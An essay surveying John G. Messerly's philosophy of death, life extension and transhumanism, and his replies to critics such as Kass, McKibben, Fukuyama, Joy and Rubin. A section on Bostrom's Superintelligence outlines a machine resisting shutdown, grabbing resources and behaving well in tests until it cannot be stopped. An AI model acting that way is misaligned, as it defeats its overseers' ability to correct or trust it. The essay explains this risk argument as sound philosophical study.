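# John G. Messerly on transhumanism, superintelligence and the meaning of life

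## Who is John Messerly, and what question is he trying to answer?

John G. Messerly is an American philosopher who writes about death, technology and the meaning of life, mostly on his blog, *Reason and Meaning*. He argues that death limits how meaningful a life can be, that science might one day remove that limit, and that nobody can promise it will. This puts him among the transhumanists, who think it both possible and desirable to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits.

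The philosopher Max More offered an early definition of transhumanism in 1990. In the version Bruere (2015) quotes in *Transhumanism*, it is a class of "philosophies of life" that aim to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form, and to speed it up, through science and technology. More added that "life-promoting principles and values" should guide the work. This wide definition covers both people who would like a few more healthy decades and people who hope to become posthuman, meaning so changed that they would no longer count as human.

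Messerly has mostly written in favor of the more ambitious kind of transhumanism. In *Is Transhumanism A Religion?*, Messerly (2018) concedes that transhumanists and religious believers want some of the same things, including infinite being and infinite bliss. He thinks the likeness stops there, because transhumanists mean to build the kind of heaven that believers imagine. He has since become a little less attached to the movement. In a blog post of March 22, 2026, he described himself as "an ardent transhumanist in my early years" and said he still was one to some extent.

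### Career

Messerly received his doctorate in philosophy from Saint Louis University in 1992. He then taught for many years in the philosophy and computer science departments at the University of Texas at Austin, according to *New Affiliate Scholars* (2014), the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) notice announcing his appointment. His courses there dealt with the ethical and philosophical implications of new technologies. Messerly writes in a post that for one of them, a computer science class called "Philosophical Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics", he used some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on "Friendly AI", the problem of building a machine intelligence that would be good to humans. By 2014 he was an adjunct professor at Seattle University, and by April 2026 he was calling himself retired.

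One of his books, *Piaget's Conception of Evolution*, is about Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who trained as a biologist and is best known for a theory of how children's thinking develops. The author biography on AbeBooks' *John G. Messerly* page lists the book as an Outstanding Academic Book of *Choice*, a magazine that reviews books for American college libraries. It also lists a chapter by Messerly on Piaget's biology in the *Cambridge Companion to Piaget*, and some teaching at Saint Louis University. Live Forever Club's *John G. Messerly* page has almost the same biography word for word, so the two pages count as one source, and Messerly probably supplied it. The IEET notice mentions books on "evolutionary philosophy" but does not name Piaget.

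Like that book, Messerly's later work deals with evolution. He says he is interested in what we can learn about meaning in life from technological and cosmic evolution. Cosmic evolution here means the history of the universe seen as one process, leading from matter to life, mind and culture. He has pursued the subject as an affiliate of the Evolution, Complexity and Cognition group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and, from November 2014, as an affiliate scholar of the IEET.

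The IEET is a think tank that calls its position "technoprogressive". According to its *2024 Progress Report 2025 Plans* (2024), technological progress can improve human life if the technologies are safe and fairly shared. This conditional optimism suits Messerly, who rarely predicts a good future without adding that a terrible one is also possible.

### The blog

Messerly was blogging daily when the IEET appointed him. More recently he has posted about once a week, with ten posts between February 8 and April 19, 2026. They include a tribute to a plant-based diet, an account of the racing heart he suffered after last seeing his dying brother, three posts on whether a looser idea of the self can ease the fear of death, and two on the danger of artificial intelligence.

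Anyone quoting Messerly's blog has to check who wrote the passage. On April 19 he reprinted, with permission, a full essay by the neuroscientist W. Alex Foxworthy, *The Arrow and the Leap* (2026), and added his own remarks in square brackets. He warned at the top that the essay matched much of his thinking but not all of it. Where Foxworthy writes that a life is not meaningless just because it will end, Messerly adds that a longer life is potentially more meaningful than a shorter one, and that one need not be a nihilist to think so. The remark is only two sentences in an essay of several thousand words, but it concerns the point his whole position depends on.

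Other posts are organised differently. In March 2026 Messerly summarised the historian Will Durant's thoughts on the human life cycle, quoted a long passage, and then gave his objections under the heading "Reflections". A February post on an essay by the dying philosopher David Rönnegard is nearly all summary, with a line of thanks at the end. Several recent posts on the self also contain long extracts that Messerly labels "AI overview", so readers need to distinguish his own writing from AI text as well. He wrote in March that doing philosophy "has suddenly become a matter of consulting AI", and he was not sure where that would lead.

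The IEET also carried his essays on its own site. Messerly's *Cosmic Evolution and the Meaning of Life* (2015) begins with the words "All of this got me to thinking" and mentions a video that it never describes. It reads like a blog post from a running series, republished without the earlier posts. An essay on the institute's site may therefore look like a finished position paper when Messerly wrote it as part of a conversation with his correspondents. The IEET published more of his essays in 2016 and 2018.

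### Who reads him

His audience seems to be general readers more than specialists. Oxford University Press's *Reason and Meaning (John G. Messerly website)* is a short list of links that includes his one-man blog and the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article on the meaning of life. Another Oxford University Press list has the same two links and adds the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* article. These lists are evidence that a publisher thinks the blog is worth reading, but not that philosophers debate his arguments in journals. The magazine Salon has an author page for him, *John G. Messerly*, and his biography also lists *Scientia Salon* and *Humanity+ Magazine*.

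The well-known Christian philosopher William Lane Craig answered Messerly at length in April 2015, in a podcast episode about Messerly's short essay "The Meaning of Life in Brief". The transcript, Reasonable Faith's *Transhumanism and the Meaning of Life* (2015), quotes most of the essay paragraph by paragraph, with Craig's replies in between. Messerly had provoked Craig by calling him, in another article, "a true enemy of the future" who would have been at home in the Dark Ages.

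### The 2013 book

Messerly's most systematic work is *The Meaning of Life: Religious, Philosophical, Transhumanist, and Scientific Perspectives* (2013), a 362-page paperback from Darwin & Hume Publishers. Its blurb promotes it as the first book to summarise what the important contemporary theologians, philosophers and scientists have written on the question. The coverage is broad, with nearly a hundred thinkers according to one reader's detailed summary.

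Messerly groups the writers he surveys by their answers, so Arthur Schopenhauer, who died in 1860, appears with the contemporary philosopher Simon Critchley. The survey includes religious answers, which the reader's summary covers only briefly, then agnostics, nihilists and two kinds of naturalist, those who think people create meaning and those who think people discover at least some of it. The last third of the book turns to death and discusses writers including Leo Tolstoy, David Benatar and Nick Bostrom. The next chapters draw on Daniel Dennett and the inventor Ray Kurzweil to discuss whether humans can and should defeat death. Others draw on Durant, Steven Pinker and Michael Shermer to discuss whether evolution and progress make the cosmos itself meaningful.

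The groups overlap. Paul Edwards and Kai Nielsen appear both among the agnostics and among the naturalists who think we create our own meaning. These positions are compatible, because a philosopher can think "What is the meaning of everything?" is a confused question and still think a person's life has whatever meaning that person gives it.

### The question

Messerly considers the meaning of life the most fundamental question people face. In the essay that Reasonable Faith quotes, he asks what a single life means, or what it is for, "in the context of all that was, is, or could be". The words "could be" are important because they extend the question to possible futures, including ones in which technology has changed what a life is. If the question covered only the world as it is, an answer would have to take the ordinary human lifespan as given.

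He sorts the possible answers into five.

Supernaturalists hold that meaning comes from a god or gods. For example, a woman might believe that her life matters because God put her on earth to care for the sick.

Sceptics, whom the 2013 book calls agnostics, doubt that the question has an answer, or that anyone could know it. The reader's summary of *The Meaning of Life* gives the example "Why is speech yellow?", which has no answer because it makes no sense. Some philosophers think "What does it all mean?" is senseless in a similar way, since anything that gave meaning to everything would have to be outside everything. Others think the question makes sense, but that we can't answer it until we see where all life is heading, which nobody has yet seen.

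Nihilists say that life has no meaning. Messerly defines nihilism broadly, as the denial of at least one of the things people think make life good, such as knowledge, values or meaning. His standard example is Albert Camus, who held that our lives are futile and that we should live in defiance of that. Few of the nihilists in the book recommend despair. Thomas Nagel suggests irony, and Simon Critchley suggests enjoying the pleasures within reach.

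Subjectivists are naturalists, people who look for meaning only in the natural world. They think we create meaning by caring about things. If collecting baseball cards matters greatly to a collector, that is enough for it to add meaning to the collector's life.

Objectivists are naturalists who think meaning also depends on what a person cares about, because some things are worth caring about and others much less so, whatever that person feels. The philosopher Susan Wolf places meaning where "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", so a doctor who loves medicine has it, and someone devoted to a trivial hobby may not. None of the objectivists in Messerly's survey claims that meaning is wholly independent of human minds. He finds that most of them converge on the idea that people find meaning by engaging with what is good, true and beautiful.

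Messerly concludes that none of the five answers is entirely satisfactory, though he does not think they are all equally bad. The reader's summary presents them almost as a progression. Scepticism fails to calm the suspicion that there is an answer and that the nihilists have it, and subjectivism leaves people wondering whether doing what they like can really be all there is to it. This is the reader's wording, and Messerly's own objections may differ in detail, but we have his reasons for rejecting the religious answer in his own words.

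### Why a god's plan is not enough

Messerly first makes the common objection that religious answers depend on doubtful assumptions about a supernatural realm and may be false. His more interesting objection applies even if they are true. If a god has a plan that includes you, he asks, how does that make your life meaningful? Being part of your parents' plan, or your country's, does not necessarily do so. Replying that gods are by nature a source of meaning does not help, because Messerly then asks how they provide it, and why something else can be the source of your meaning if you cannot.

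In an example from the reader's summary of *The Meaning of Life*, we find out that the purpose of life on earth is to feed a race of bloodthirsty aliens. We would then have a purpose, assigned by beings more powerful than ourselves, but nobody would feel that life had become more meaningful. People want a purpose worth serving, and they have to judge its worth for themselves. Even a believer who knew the divine plan in full would have to decide to live by it.

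Craig answers that Messerly has the wrong sort of being in mind. Messerly writes of "the gods", as if the God of Christianity were the same kind of being as Thor. According to Reasonable Faith, Craig means by God what Saint Anselm meant, the greatest conceivable being, who is goodness itself. This answers the examples of aliens and overbearing parents, because their plans can be cruel or petty and a perfectly good being's could not. It is less clear that it explains how God would give our lives meaning. Craig says that eternal life in relationship with infinite goodness fills our lives with meaning, but someone who shares Messerly's puzzlement could fairly ask what the relationship adds that the goodness did not already supply.

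Still, Messerly's argument proves less than his tone suggests. It shows that "because a god wants it" is an incomplete answer until someone explains why it is good that the god wants it. A believer could accept this and keep believing, because the argument gives no reason to think that God does not exist or that a divine plan could not contribute to a meaningful life.

The best secular answer is to devote your life to things that you love and that deserve it. This doesn't satisfy Messerly either, but for a different reason. He doesn't object to living this way, but because people still die, he asks how even a life like that can truly satisfy "if all leads to nothingness". He accepts that a mortal life can be meaningful, but not fully.

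## Should death be optional?

Messerly put his case to a wide audience in November 2014 with *Death should be optional*, an essay in Salon. Earlier that year he had published a version with almost the same opening questions and last lines. *The Goal is This*, a Fight Aging! blog post in favor of longevity research, quotes long passages from that version.

Kurzweil and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey think technology may let humans defeat death, while others think this very unlikely. As a non-scientist, Messerly does not judge who is right and says only that "plausible scenarios" for overcoming death have appeared. He then asks whether individuals should choose immortality if they could, and whether societies should fund and promote research into achieving it.

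The scenarios are still a long way from working, and nobody can yet buy the pill Messerly discusses. Rapamycin, a drug that blocks a protein called mTOR, makes mice live longer even when started late in life, according to *Healthy life extension*. People are harder to study because a trial can't wait for its participants to die, so researchers measure things like frailty and illness instead. A 2026 review, *Is Aging a Failure to Resolve?*, calls the human results for mTOR drugs inconsistent. It also finds no proof yet that resetting cells to a younger state works in people, and rates lifestyle measures such as exercise as the best-established way to delay age-related disease. Another 2026 review, *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*, reports that the diabetes drug metformin failed to improve physical function or frailty in recent randomised trials.

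### The freedom to choose

Messerly thinks the question is straightforward for individuals, because autonomous people should decide for themselves. If your local pharmacy sells a pill that stops ageing, you should be free to take it. If you are dying and someone offers to move your consciousness into a younger cloned body, a robot or a virtual reality, you should be free to accept. The last two are examples of mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer or an artificial body. Messerly does not discuss whether the result would be you or only a copy of you.

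People should also be free to die, whether in the hope of paradise or because they do not want to go on.

Messerly asks whether people *should* choose immortality, but answers that they should be *free* to. You can think a man has a right to spend his evenings gambling and also think he is wasting his life. Most of Messerly's critics believe choosing immortality would be a mistake, and a right to choose it does not show that they are wrong.

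The appeal to autonomy is also weaker when one person's choice changes everybody else's situation. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, one of those critics, says that even if you keep your television in the closet, "you still live in a TV society" (quoted in *Enough Is Not Enough*, Moore's 2007 review of McKibben's book *Enough*). Likewise, someone who refused the pill would still live among people who had taken it and compete with them for jobs. Messerly predicts that nearly everyone will use these technologies once they work, which would increase the pressure on those who refuse. Refusers would therefore not simply keep the life they have now, though this is not a good enough reason to ban the pill.

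### Who should pay for the research?

Messerly calls the question of funding "more complex" and answers it less directly. He says that societies spend vast sums on entertainment and that science would be a better investment. He thinks the arguments for and against immortality must be judged on their merits, but that the debate will be moot once the techniques work. He expects almost everyone to choose to live, since people already pay a great deal for a few extra months in bad health.

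The prediction seems plausible, but it doesn't help a government that has to set a research budget before anyone knows whether the techniques will work. The money also has other possible uses besides entertainment. Kass (2003) points out that millions of people die each year of malaria, AIDS and malnutrition, partly because they lack more basic biotechnology. Messerly could reply with his figure of 150,000 deaths a day worldwide, but that covers deaths from every cause, including the ones Kass lists.

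Messerly clearly wants research on eradicating death to go ahead. He complains that accepting death now "impedes progress in eradicating death", and he says that we should want immortality for all conscious beings simply because death destroys complete meaning. But he never compares this research with other ways a society could improve people's health.

### Is mortality good for us?

Messerly accepts that a technology can be popular, or even inevitable, without being desirable, so he turns to three people he calls "defenders of death". Leon Kass, who chaired George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics from 2001 to 2005, regards mortality as a blessing in disguise. In his only reply specific to Kass, Messerly points out that Kass was an early opponent of in vitro fertilisation and that none of the dire consequences he predicted came about. This is a fair reason to distrust Kass's forecasts, but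 his case for mortality mostly doesn't depend on forecasts.

Kass makes that case in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (First Things, 2001), where he lists four benefits of a limited life. The first is that it keeps us interested. He doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 percent more games, or that a Don Juan would be happier with 1,250 conquests than with 1,000. The second is that a deadline makes people take their lives seriously, and the third is that knowing things pass helps us love what is beautiful. The fourth is that only people who can lose their lives can show the nobility of giving them up for something better. Kass sees no virtue, however, in the death of a child or a young adult.

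Kass also concedes that a strong desire to understand things may need no deadline, and that the best friendships seem able to keep growing indefinitely, though he calls these rare exceptions. Wisdom and love are the main things Messerly hopes to get from longer lives, so Kass half agrees with him there.

Kass also argues, though Messerly does not mention it, that people who long for immortality really want wholeness, wisdom or God, and that no amount of "more of the same" will supply them. A transhumanist can reply that posthuman life would not be more of the same. Kass answers that this amounts to wanting a great good that one can have only by becoming someone else. That seems a serious objection to a sudden transformation but a weaker one to a slow change. A ten-year-old also becomes a very different person by forty, and few of us think the child has lost out. Messerly imagines a slow change,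 in which people become posthuman by accumulating memories, skills and intelligence over a very long life.

Messerly presents McKibben's view largely as a preference. McKibben would not give up fragrant leaves and cool breezes to be like a god, because this world, with all its cruelty, is "enough". According to Moore, a Christian writer who admires the book, *Enough* ends with McKibben jogging past his neighbours' houses at night and thinking much the same thing. Moore answers that the world clearly is not enough. Messerly would agree with that, but not with Moore's recommendation of God.

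McKibben has an argument as well as a preference, so Messerly cannot answer him just by saying that he is free to remain mortal. *Passing On*, an essay in Creative Nonfiction adapted from *Enough*, argues that immortality would be a different kind of life and not just a longer one. With endless time ahead, no moment would be the right one for anything, and parents could no longer make the sacrifice of raising children who will replace them. McKibben allows that the good things in human life may survive a gradual lengthening of it, but he thinks they could not survive the removal of its outer limit, which he puts at 120 years at best. His argument leaves room for a lot of medical progress against ageing.

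Messerly answers his critics mostly as a group. He asks why they treat human nature as sacrosanct when it has produced what Hegel called the "slaughter-bench" of history, and he says we can surely do better than what mutation and selection have given us. He concedes that every way forward carries risk. His argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks human nature is too good to alter. But Kass and McKibben make a more specific claim, that certain good things depend on life having an end, and Messerly would need to address those things one at a time. He doesn't say, for example, whether people without a deadline would still finish anything.

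### Equality and human nature

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worries that only some people would get the new technologies, and that the resulting inequality would undermine liberal democracy. Messerly replies, in a single bracketed sentence, that there is already plenty of inequality. This doesn't answer Fukuyama, who can agree and still object to making it worse. If anything, today's inequality is a reason to expect the rich to get the treatments first.

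Kass, himself a critic of life extension, has a better reply. He finds it odd to warn that a technology is dehumanising and then complain that the poor won't get any. He compares this to a diner who says the food is contaminated and asks why the portions are so small. Conversely, if longer life is good, unequal access is a reason to share it more widely, as the IEET would want, rather than keep it from everyone.

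That still leaves the larger part of Fukuyama's argument, which is about equal rights. In *Transhumanism*, a short article for *Foreign Policy*, Fukuyama (2004) says these rights rest on the belief that all humans share an essence that matters far more than differences in skin color, beauty or intelligence. Since transhumanists want to modify that essence, he asks what rights the enhanced would claim and what rights the people left behind would have. One possible answer is that rights depend on a trait humans and posthumans would share, such as the ability to suffer or to plan a life. Messerly says only that transhumanists share the humanist belief in reason, freedom and tolerance. That belief does not protect anyone from posthumans who turn out to be less tolerant than transhumanists intend.

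Fukuyama also thinks that our good traits are connected to our bad ones. Without aggression we could not defend ourselves, he says, and without jealousy we would never feel love. He argues that changing one trait therefore changes the others, with results nobody can predict. Messerly's point about the slaughter-bench does not answer this, because Fukuyama already calls the human race "a pretty sorry mess" and doubts that we know how to fix it. This doubt applies most clearly to control over our desires and moods, one of the posthuman benefits Messerly lists. It applies less clearly to a pill that stops ageing without changing our characters, although Fukuyama adds that mortality helps the species as a whole to adapt.

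### Dying naturally at thirty

Messerly responds to the charge that endless life would tamper with nature by saying that things are not good just because they are natural, and that the desire for immortality is as natural as death. He is right that "natural" does not imply "good", but this removes only one objection to longer life and gives no reason to want it. It is also hard to reconcile with a later note on his blog, from April 2026, in which he said he had never been convinced that the "naturalistic fallacy" (roughly, deriving what is good from facts about nature) really is a fallacy. He could consistently hold that some natural facts bear on what is good and that the naturalness of death is not one of them, but he would have to explain how to tell which facts do.

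He also claims that for most of human history it was natural to die before 30. He confuses average life expectancy with the length of an adult life. Suppose half the people in a village die at age one and the other half at sixty. Life expectancy at birth is then about 30, though nobody dies near that age. Past averages were low largely because so many infants and children died, and people who survived childhood often lived for decades beyond 30. Kass alludes to the old figure for a full life, threescore and ten.

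The mistake matters because Messerly builds an analogy on it. He says that we now think it tragic to die at 30, and that our descendants will feel the same about dying at 80. But much of the historical gain in life expectancy came from letting more people reach an old age that some had always reached. Delaying or abolishing old age would be new. Kass can oppose that and still welcome the historical gain, as he does, without contradicting himself.

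### Who profits from death?

Messerly also sees reasons to distrust people who argue against immortality. Some of them profit from death. A church that sells immortality would lose business to a competitor that could actually provide it, and he compares such opponents to tobacco companies disputing the evidence that smoking causes cancer. Others have built their whole worldview around dying and an afterlife. He quotes the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce on how tenaciously we cling to what we already believe.

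This may well explain some of the opposition, but having something to gain doesn't make a person's argument worse. The suspicion also fits Messerly's named opponents poorly. Kass says explicitly that he is leaving aside the question of life after death, and Moore complains that McKibben's book offers no ultimate hope. Opponents can question motives too. McKibben describes the scientists who pursue immortality as "freaked out" by death, and notes that one of them has raised a lot of venture capital.

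### What would people do with the time?

In favor of making death optional, Messerly argues that seventy or eighty years are too few for all that a person could learn, create and love. He thinks the late works of Sophocles, Bertrand Russell and George Bernard Shaw show a maturity that young people don't have, and that these writers attained it because they lived long. He asks us to imagine Newton, Shakespeare or Einstein enriching the world for centuries.

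This argument is attractive, but Messerly has picked his examples carefully. He also cites Beethoven's last quartets, but Beethoven died at 56. McKibben points out that Mozart did all his work before 35. Kass thinks most people, even healthy ones, lose their freshness as they age and stop aspiring to anything great. And technology that could keep someone like Lincoln alive would also keep tyrants alive. Still, Messerly's argument doesn't require everyone who lives longer to become wise. If some people would go on growing, then death at eighty deprives them of that growth.

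In *Ephemeroi*, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2019) denies that death is as bad as transhumanists think. He argues that we can be wounded, while a rock can only break, because our existence matters to us and we can lose it. Immortal gods would have nothing to lose, he says, and so would not care about anything. In his view, our vulnerability connects us to other people and makes life an adventure. He says transhumanists remind him of a pampered child wailing that life isn't fair. He recommends poise, by which he means the strength to live with imperfection and the risk of getting hurt.

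Hauskeller gives a good reason not to want to be invulnerable, but Messerly's pill would not make anyone invulnerable. A person who had stopped ageing could still be killed by a falling brick or a patch of black ice, both of which are on Hauskeller's own list of things that can kill us. They could also still lose their friends or have their heart broken.

Hauskeller is more persuasive when he asks why a longer life should be more meaningful. He says lives seem meaningless when the things we can do don't seem worth doing, not usually because there are too many things we never get to do, and more time won't fix that. Messerly can accept this, since he claims only that a longer life is *potentially* more meaningful. Someone who is tired of everything at eighty would gain nothing from another eighty years, and under Messerly's proposal would be free to refuse them.

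## What does he make of the hopes and fears about intelligent machines?

Two of the ways to escape death that Messerly describes, a robotic body and a virtual reality, would need far better computers and robots than anyone has built. In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued that such machines might wipe us out and that we should give up some of the research leading to them. Joy had also worked on the Berkeley version of Unix, so it was hard to dismiss him as someone who disliked computers. Messerly has replied to him at least twice.

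### Bill Joy's warning

Joy writes in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, that his alarm began in a hotel bar in 1998, where he heard Kurzweil tell the philosopher John Searle that humans were going to become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his next book, which described near immortality through robotics, and Joy felt sure it understated the chance of a bad outcome.

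Joy was most troubled by a passage Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. People then let machines make more and more decisions, because the results are better, until society is so complicated that turning the machines off would amount to suicide. If humans keep control, it belongs to a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else's work. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

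Joy's own argument is mostly that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large programmes. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group, or one angry person, could cause a catastrophe. He worried about an engineered plague that kills selectively, and about "gray goo", tiny replicators that might spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere in days.

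He considers and rejects some other solutions. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and our problems might follow us there. A defensive shield of tiny machines, acting as an immune system for the biosphere, might attack the biosphere itself. That leaves what he calls relinquishment, giving up certain lines of research because their products are too dangerous. His precedents are the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. He admits that checking compliance would be harder for this research because it is commercial. Inspectors would have to look inside companies, which would somewhat compromise privacy and trade secrets.

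Joy thought it quite likely that within 20 years someone would make the breakthrough needed for molecular assemblers, machines that build things atom by atom, but by 2020 nobody had built one. His precedent is also weaker than he suggests, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. But the point about copying doesn't depend on nanotechnology, since viruses already copy themselves.

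Transhumanists quickly objected. Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, placed Joy in a long line of "theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who attacked the pursuit of knowledge. That comparison doesn't address whether Joy is right about the danger. Kurzweil gave a better reply when he asked whether we should tell millions of people with cancer that we are cancelling bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the technology. The legal scholar John McGinnis later argued that a ban on advanced AI wouldn't work because the research is easy to hide, and that it would be better to develop friendly AI faster than other kinds.

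Messerly (2003) played on Joy's title in *I'm glad the future doesn't need us* and called Joy's futurism pessimistic. He published another critique of Joy's essay on his blog in February 2016. The 2003 title makes clear that he welcomes the future Joy fears, but most people would want a reason to welcome it too.

In his Salon essay, Messerly mentions Joy only briefly, as someone who thinks technologies for defeating death are feasible but "morally reprehensible". Joy's complaint is slightly different. He says that we shouldn't pursue near immortality without counting the added risk of extinction, and that a society based on altruism might be a better utopia to aim for. He doesn't say that it would be wicked to live for centuries. Someone who badly wants to live forever could agree with Joy about the danger, and would have more to lose than most people if he is right.

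### Mind children

Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec give different reasons for welcoming intelligent machines. Kurzweil expects technological progress to keep accelerating and people to merge with their machines, so that the superior intelligence of the future would be ours. In October 2025 he was still predicting that we would have "fully merged with AI" by 2045 and that our intelligence would expand a millionfold, according to MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025).

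Moravec thinks of intelligent machines as our heirs. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) describes human beings as built from about a billion bits of genetic information, which evolution found by blind chance over at least three billion years. Learning is a faster kind of evolution because it stores information in connections between cells that can change during a lifetime. On this view, it isn't so strange that the next step should happen outside biology. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) predicted that machines would reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. He calls them "children of our minds" because they will grow from us, "learn our skills, and share our goals and values".

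Messerly draws on both of them. He puts them first in his list of "serious thinkers" who think technology may defeat death. Near the end of the Salon essay, he also borrows Moravec's metaphor, imagining that our "mind children" may shed "the robotic equivalent of tears" over our short and painful lives.

If we think of intelligent machines as our children, a world that no longer needs us is an ordinary and rather happy event on a very large scale, since parents expect their children to outlive them and hope they will do better. But Joy thinks a robotic existence would probably be unlike a human one in any sense we understand, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

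Moravec's forecasts are less comforting than his metaphor. In a passage that Joy quotes, he compares humans with the marsupials of South America, most of which died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north. In a completely free market, he says, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until biological humans could no longer afford to live. Governments could tax the robots and support people in style, "perhaps for a long while". This may happen, but few parents would regard it as a success. Messerly's weeping robots care about us, but robots could compete in Moravec's market without doing so.

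It also matters which of the two futures we get, because Messerly wants death to be optional for individuals. A gradual merger with machines might make it optional, if people remained the same people afterwards. If robots only succeeded us, we would still die. Messerly might take comfort in what the robots went on to do, but he would need a separate argument to justify that comfort.

### Charles Rubin and the "extinctionists"

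The opposing case appears on the IEET's site under Messerly's name, so someone reading quickly could easily mistake it for his own. In *Summary of Charles T. Rubin’s, “Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature”*, Messerly (2016) sets out a 2003 article by Rubin, a political scientist at Duquesne University. Rubin calls Kurzweil and Moravec "extinctionists". He argues that their future is neither necessary nor desirable, leaving aside whether it is possible.

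On necessity, Rubin asks why we should hasten our own extinction just because evolution may be heading that way, rather than destroy the machines. On desirability, he says that transhumanists want power over human limitations because they see us as an evolutionary accident to be improved upon. But the robots we became would bear little resemblance to us, especially without bodies, so it isn't clear that any of us would survive to enjoy that power. We also can't know that we would like the result, just as one of our primate ancestors could not have imagined a good human life and would be uncomfortable in our world. Rubin adds that love, courage and charity may depend on our being finite, a view close to Kass's.

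The summary ends with Rubin's conclusion that we should reject transhumanist ideals and accept our finitude. Messerly reports this view there without adopting it or replying to it. In a paragraph below Messerly's biography on the same page, someone calls Rubin "a bit Panglossian" and asks how his praise of the human condition would sound to the sick and the poor. This looks like a reader's comment, so it would be unwise to attribute it to Messerly.

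Messerly has also used the comparison with primates, but to explain the appeal of becoming posthuman. In the Salon essay, he writes that people want this partly to reach intellectual heights as far above human genius as humans are above other primates. Hardly anyone would choose to go back to being an ape, but this supports Messerly less than it seems to, because Rubin's worry is about whether the ape had any reason to want humans to come into existence. Our preference shows only that the beings who exist after a change tend to be content with it, and that would be true of many changes we would be right to resist.

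The best answer to Rubin is probably that the change would be slow, which also helps against Kass. Joy got this answer from his friend Danny Hillis, who had built supercomputers and said that we would get used to it. Hillis was fond of his body, but he would take a silicon one if it let him live to 200. The slowness of the change has some force against Rubin's claim that the self would disappear in the transition, but none if we build robots separately and they then replace us.

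Rubin is less ambitious than Joy about what to do. He accepts that military, medical, commercial and intellectual incentives will keep technology moving and that limiting it is unrealistic. He would teach people to value the things about being human that machines can't match, hoping to stop or at least slow the trend.

### Bostrom's argument

Joy was mostly afraid of what people might release, while Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped to found the IEET, is more afraid of what a machine might do by itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compares our future position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves.

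1. Once a machine is good enough at designing machines, it can improve itself, and each improvement makes the next one easier. It might go from about human ability to superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds ours in virtually all domains, within years or even days. This is the "intelligence explosion".
2. Being intelligent does not bring good goals with it. A very capable machine could have almost any goal, including one as pointless as making as many paper clips as possible.
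3. Very different goals call for similar means. Whatever the machine's goal is, the machine will usually get further if it keeps running, keeps that goal, becomes more capable and acquires more resources. People who might switch it off, or who are using the resources, are then in the way.
4. Control is hard to add later. A machine with bad goals would do best to behave well while we can still stop it, so its good behavior in tests is weak evidence. Stating the goal is difficult too. A machine built to make us happy might do it by putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains.

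Bostrom concludes that we have to solve the control problem before we build a superintelligent machine, because we may not get a second try. Our one advantage over gorillas, whose fate now depends on humans, is that we can shape the more intelligent being before it exists.

Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in the journal *Futures*, judged it clearer and more rigorous than earlier writing on the subject. Others reject particular steps in Bostrom's argument. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* opens a series of five forum posts that argues against a fast intelligence explosion and disputes his account of what an AI would be motivated to do. A slower change would give people more chances to notice and correct mistakes, but the second step could still be true, and that is the step that causes trouble for "mind children". Moravec expects machines to share our goals and values because they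 grow from us, but if Bostrom is right, they will do so only if somebody works out how to make them.

Another contributor to the IEET site complains that Bostrom's conception of existential risk, a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects, is "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". That seems unfair, because Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could be enormously good for us, and someone can want that outcome and still be cautious about the risks.

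### What would trouble a superintelligence?

Messerly (2015), *Will Superintelligences Experience Philosophical Distress?*, appeared about half a year after Bostrom's book and doesn't mention it. Messerly worries instead that our "superintelligent descendents" might find the true answers to old philosophical questions and dislike them. In the opening, which the blog Afflictor quotes, he asks what is real, what is valuable and whether we are free. Most of us live with stock answers, such as that this world is real and happiness is valuable. Our descendants might learn that they live in a simulation, or a simulation inside a simulation, or that free will is an illusion.

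Messerly says superintelligence may be "as much of a curse as a blessing", but he isn't too concerned, because he would rather know the truth than be ignorant. He writes, "I don't want to be human; I want to be post-human." Afflictor is even less concerned, and thinks a superintelligence would adapt to disappointing news at least as well as we do.

The curse Messerly describes here falls on the superintelligence itself, and he doesn't ask what the superintelligence might do to everyone else. He imagines, for example, that we program AIs to pursue happiness and then find out that happiness isn't worthwhile. Bostrom worries that a machine with the same goal might implant electrodes in the pleasure centers of our brains. Such a machine could be a disaster even if it had no philosophical doubts.

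Messerly knew of the danger that a superintelligence could harm us, since he had taught Yudkowsky's writing on Friendly AI in Texas. He is probably calm about it because he assumes that we will become the superintelligence, which would leave nobody for it to harm. He calls the superintelligences our "descendents" and describes the choice as whether "we" stay ignorant or "become more intelligent". His calm is reasonable if we get this future, which is also Kurzweil's, but his essay doesn't apply if we get a separate machine instead. The essay also shouldn't be treated as his last word, because two of his posts in early 2026 were about the danger of AI.

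Messerly ends with Tennyson's Ulysses, who sets out again in old age knowing that he may reach the Happy Isles or that "the gulfs will wash us down". The poem suits someone deciding what to do with his own life, since Ulysses leaves a son to govern Ithaca and its people will be fine if his ship sinks. Messerly says "I'll take my chances", but with the machines that Joy and Bostrom describe, he would also be taking chances for everyone else, including people who would not choose the risk.

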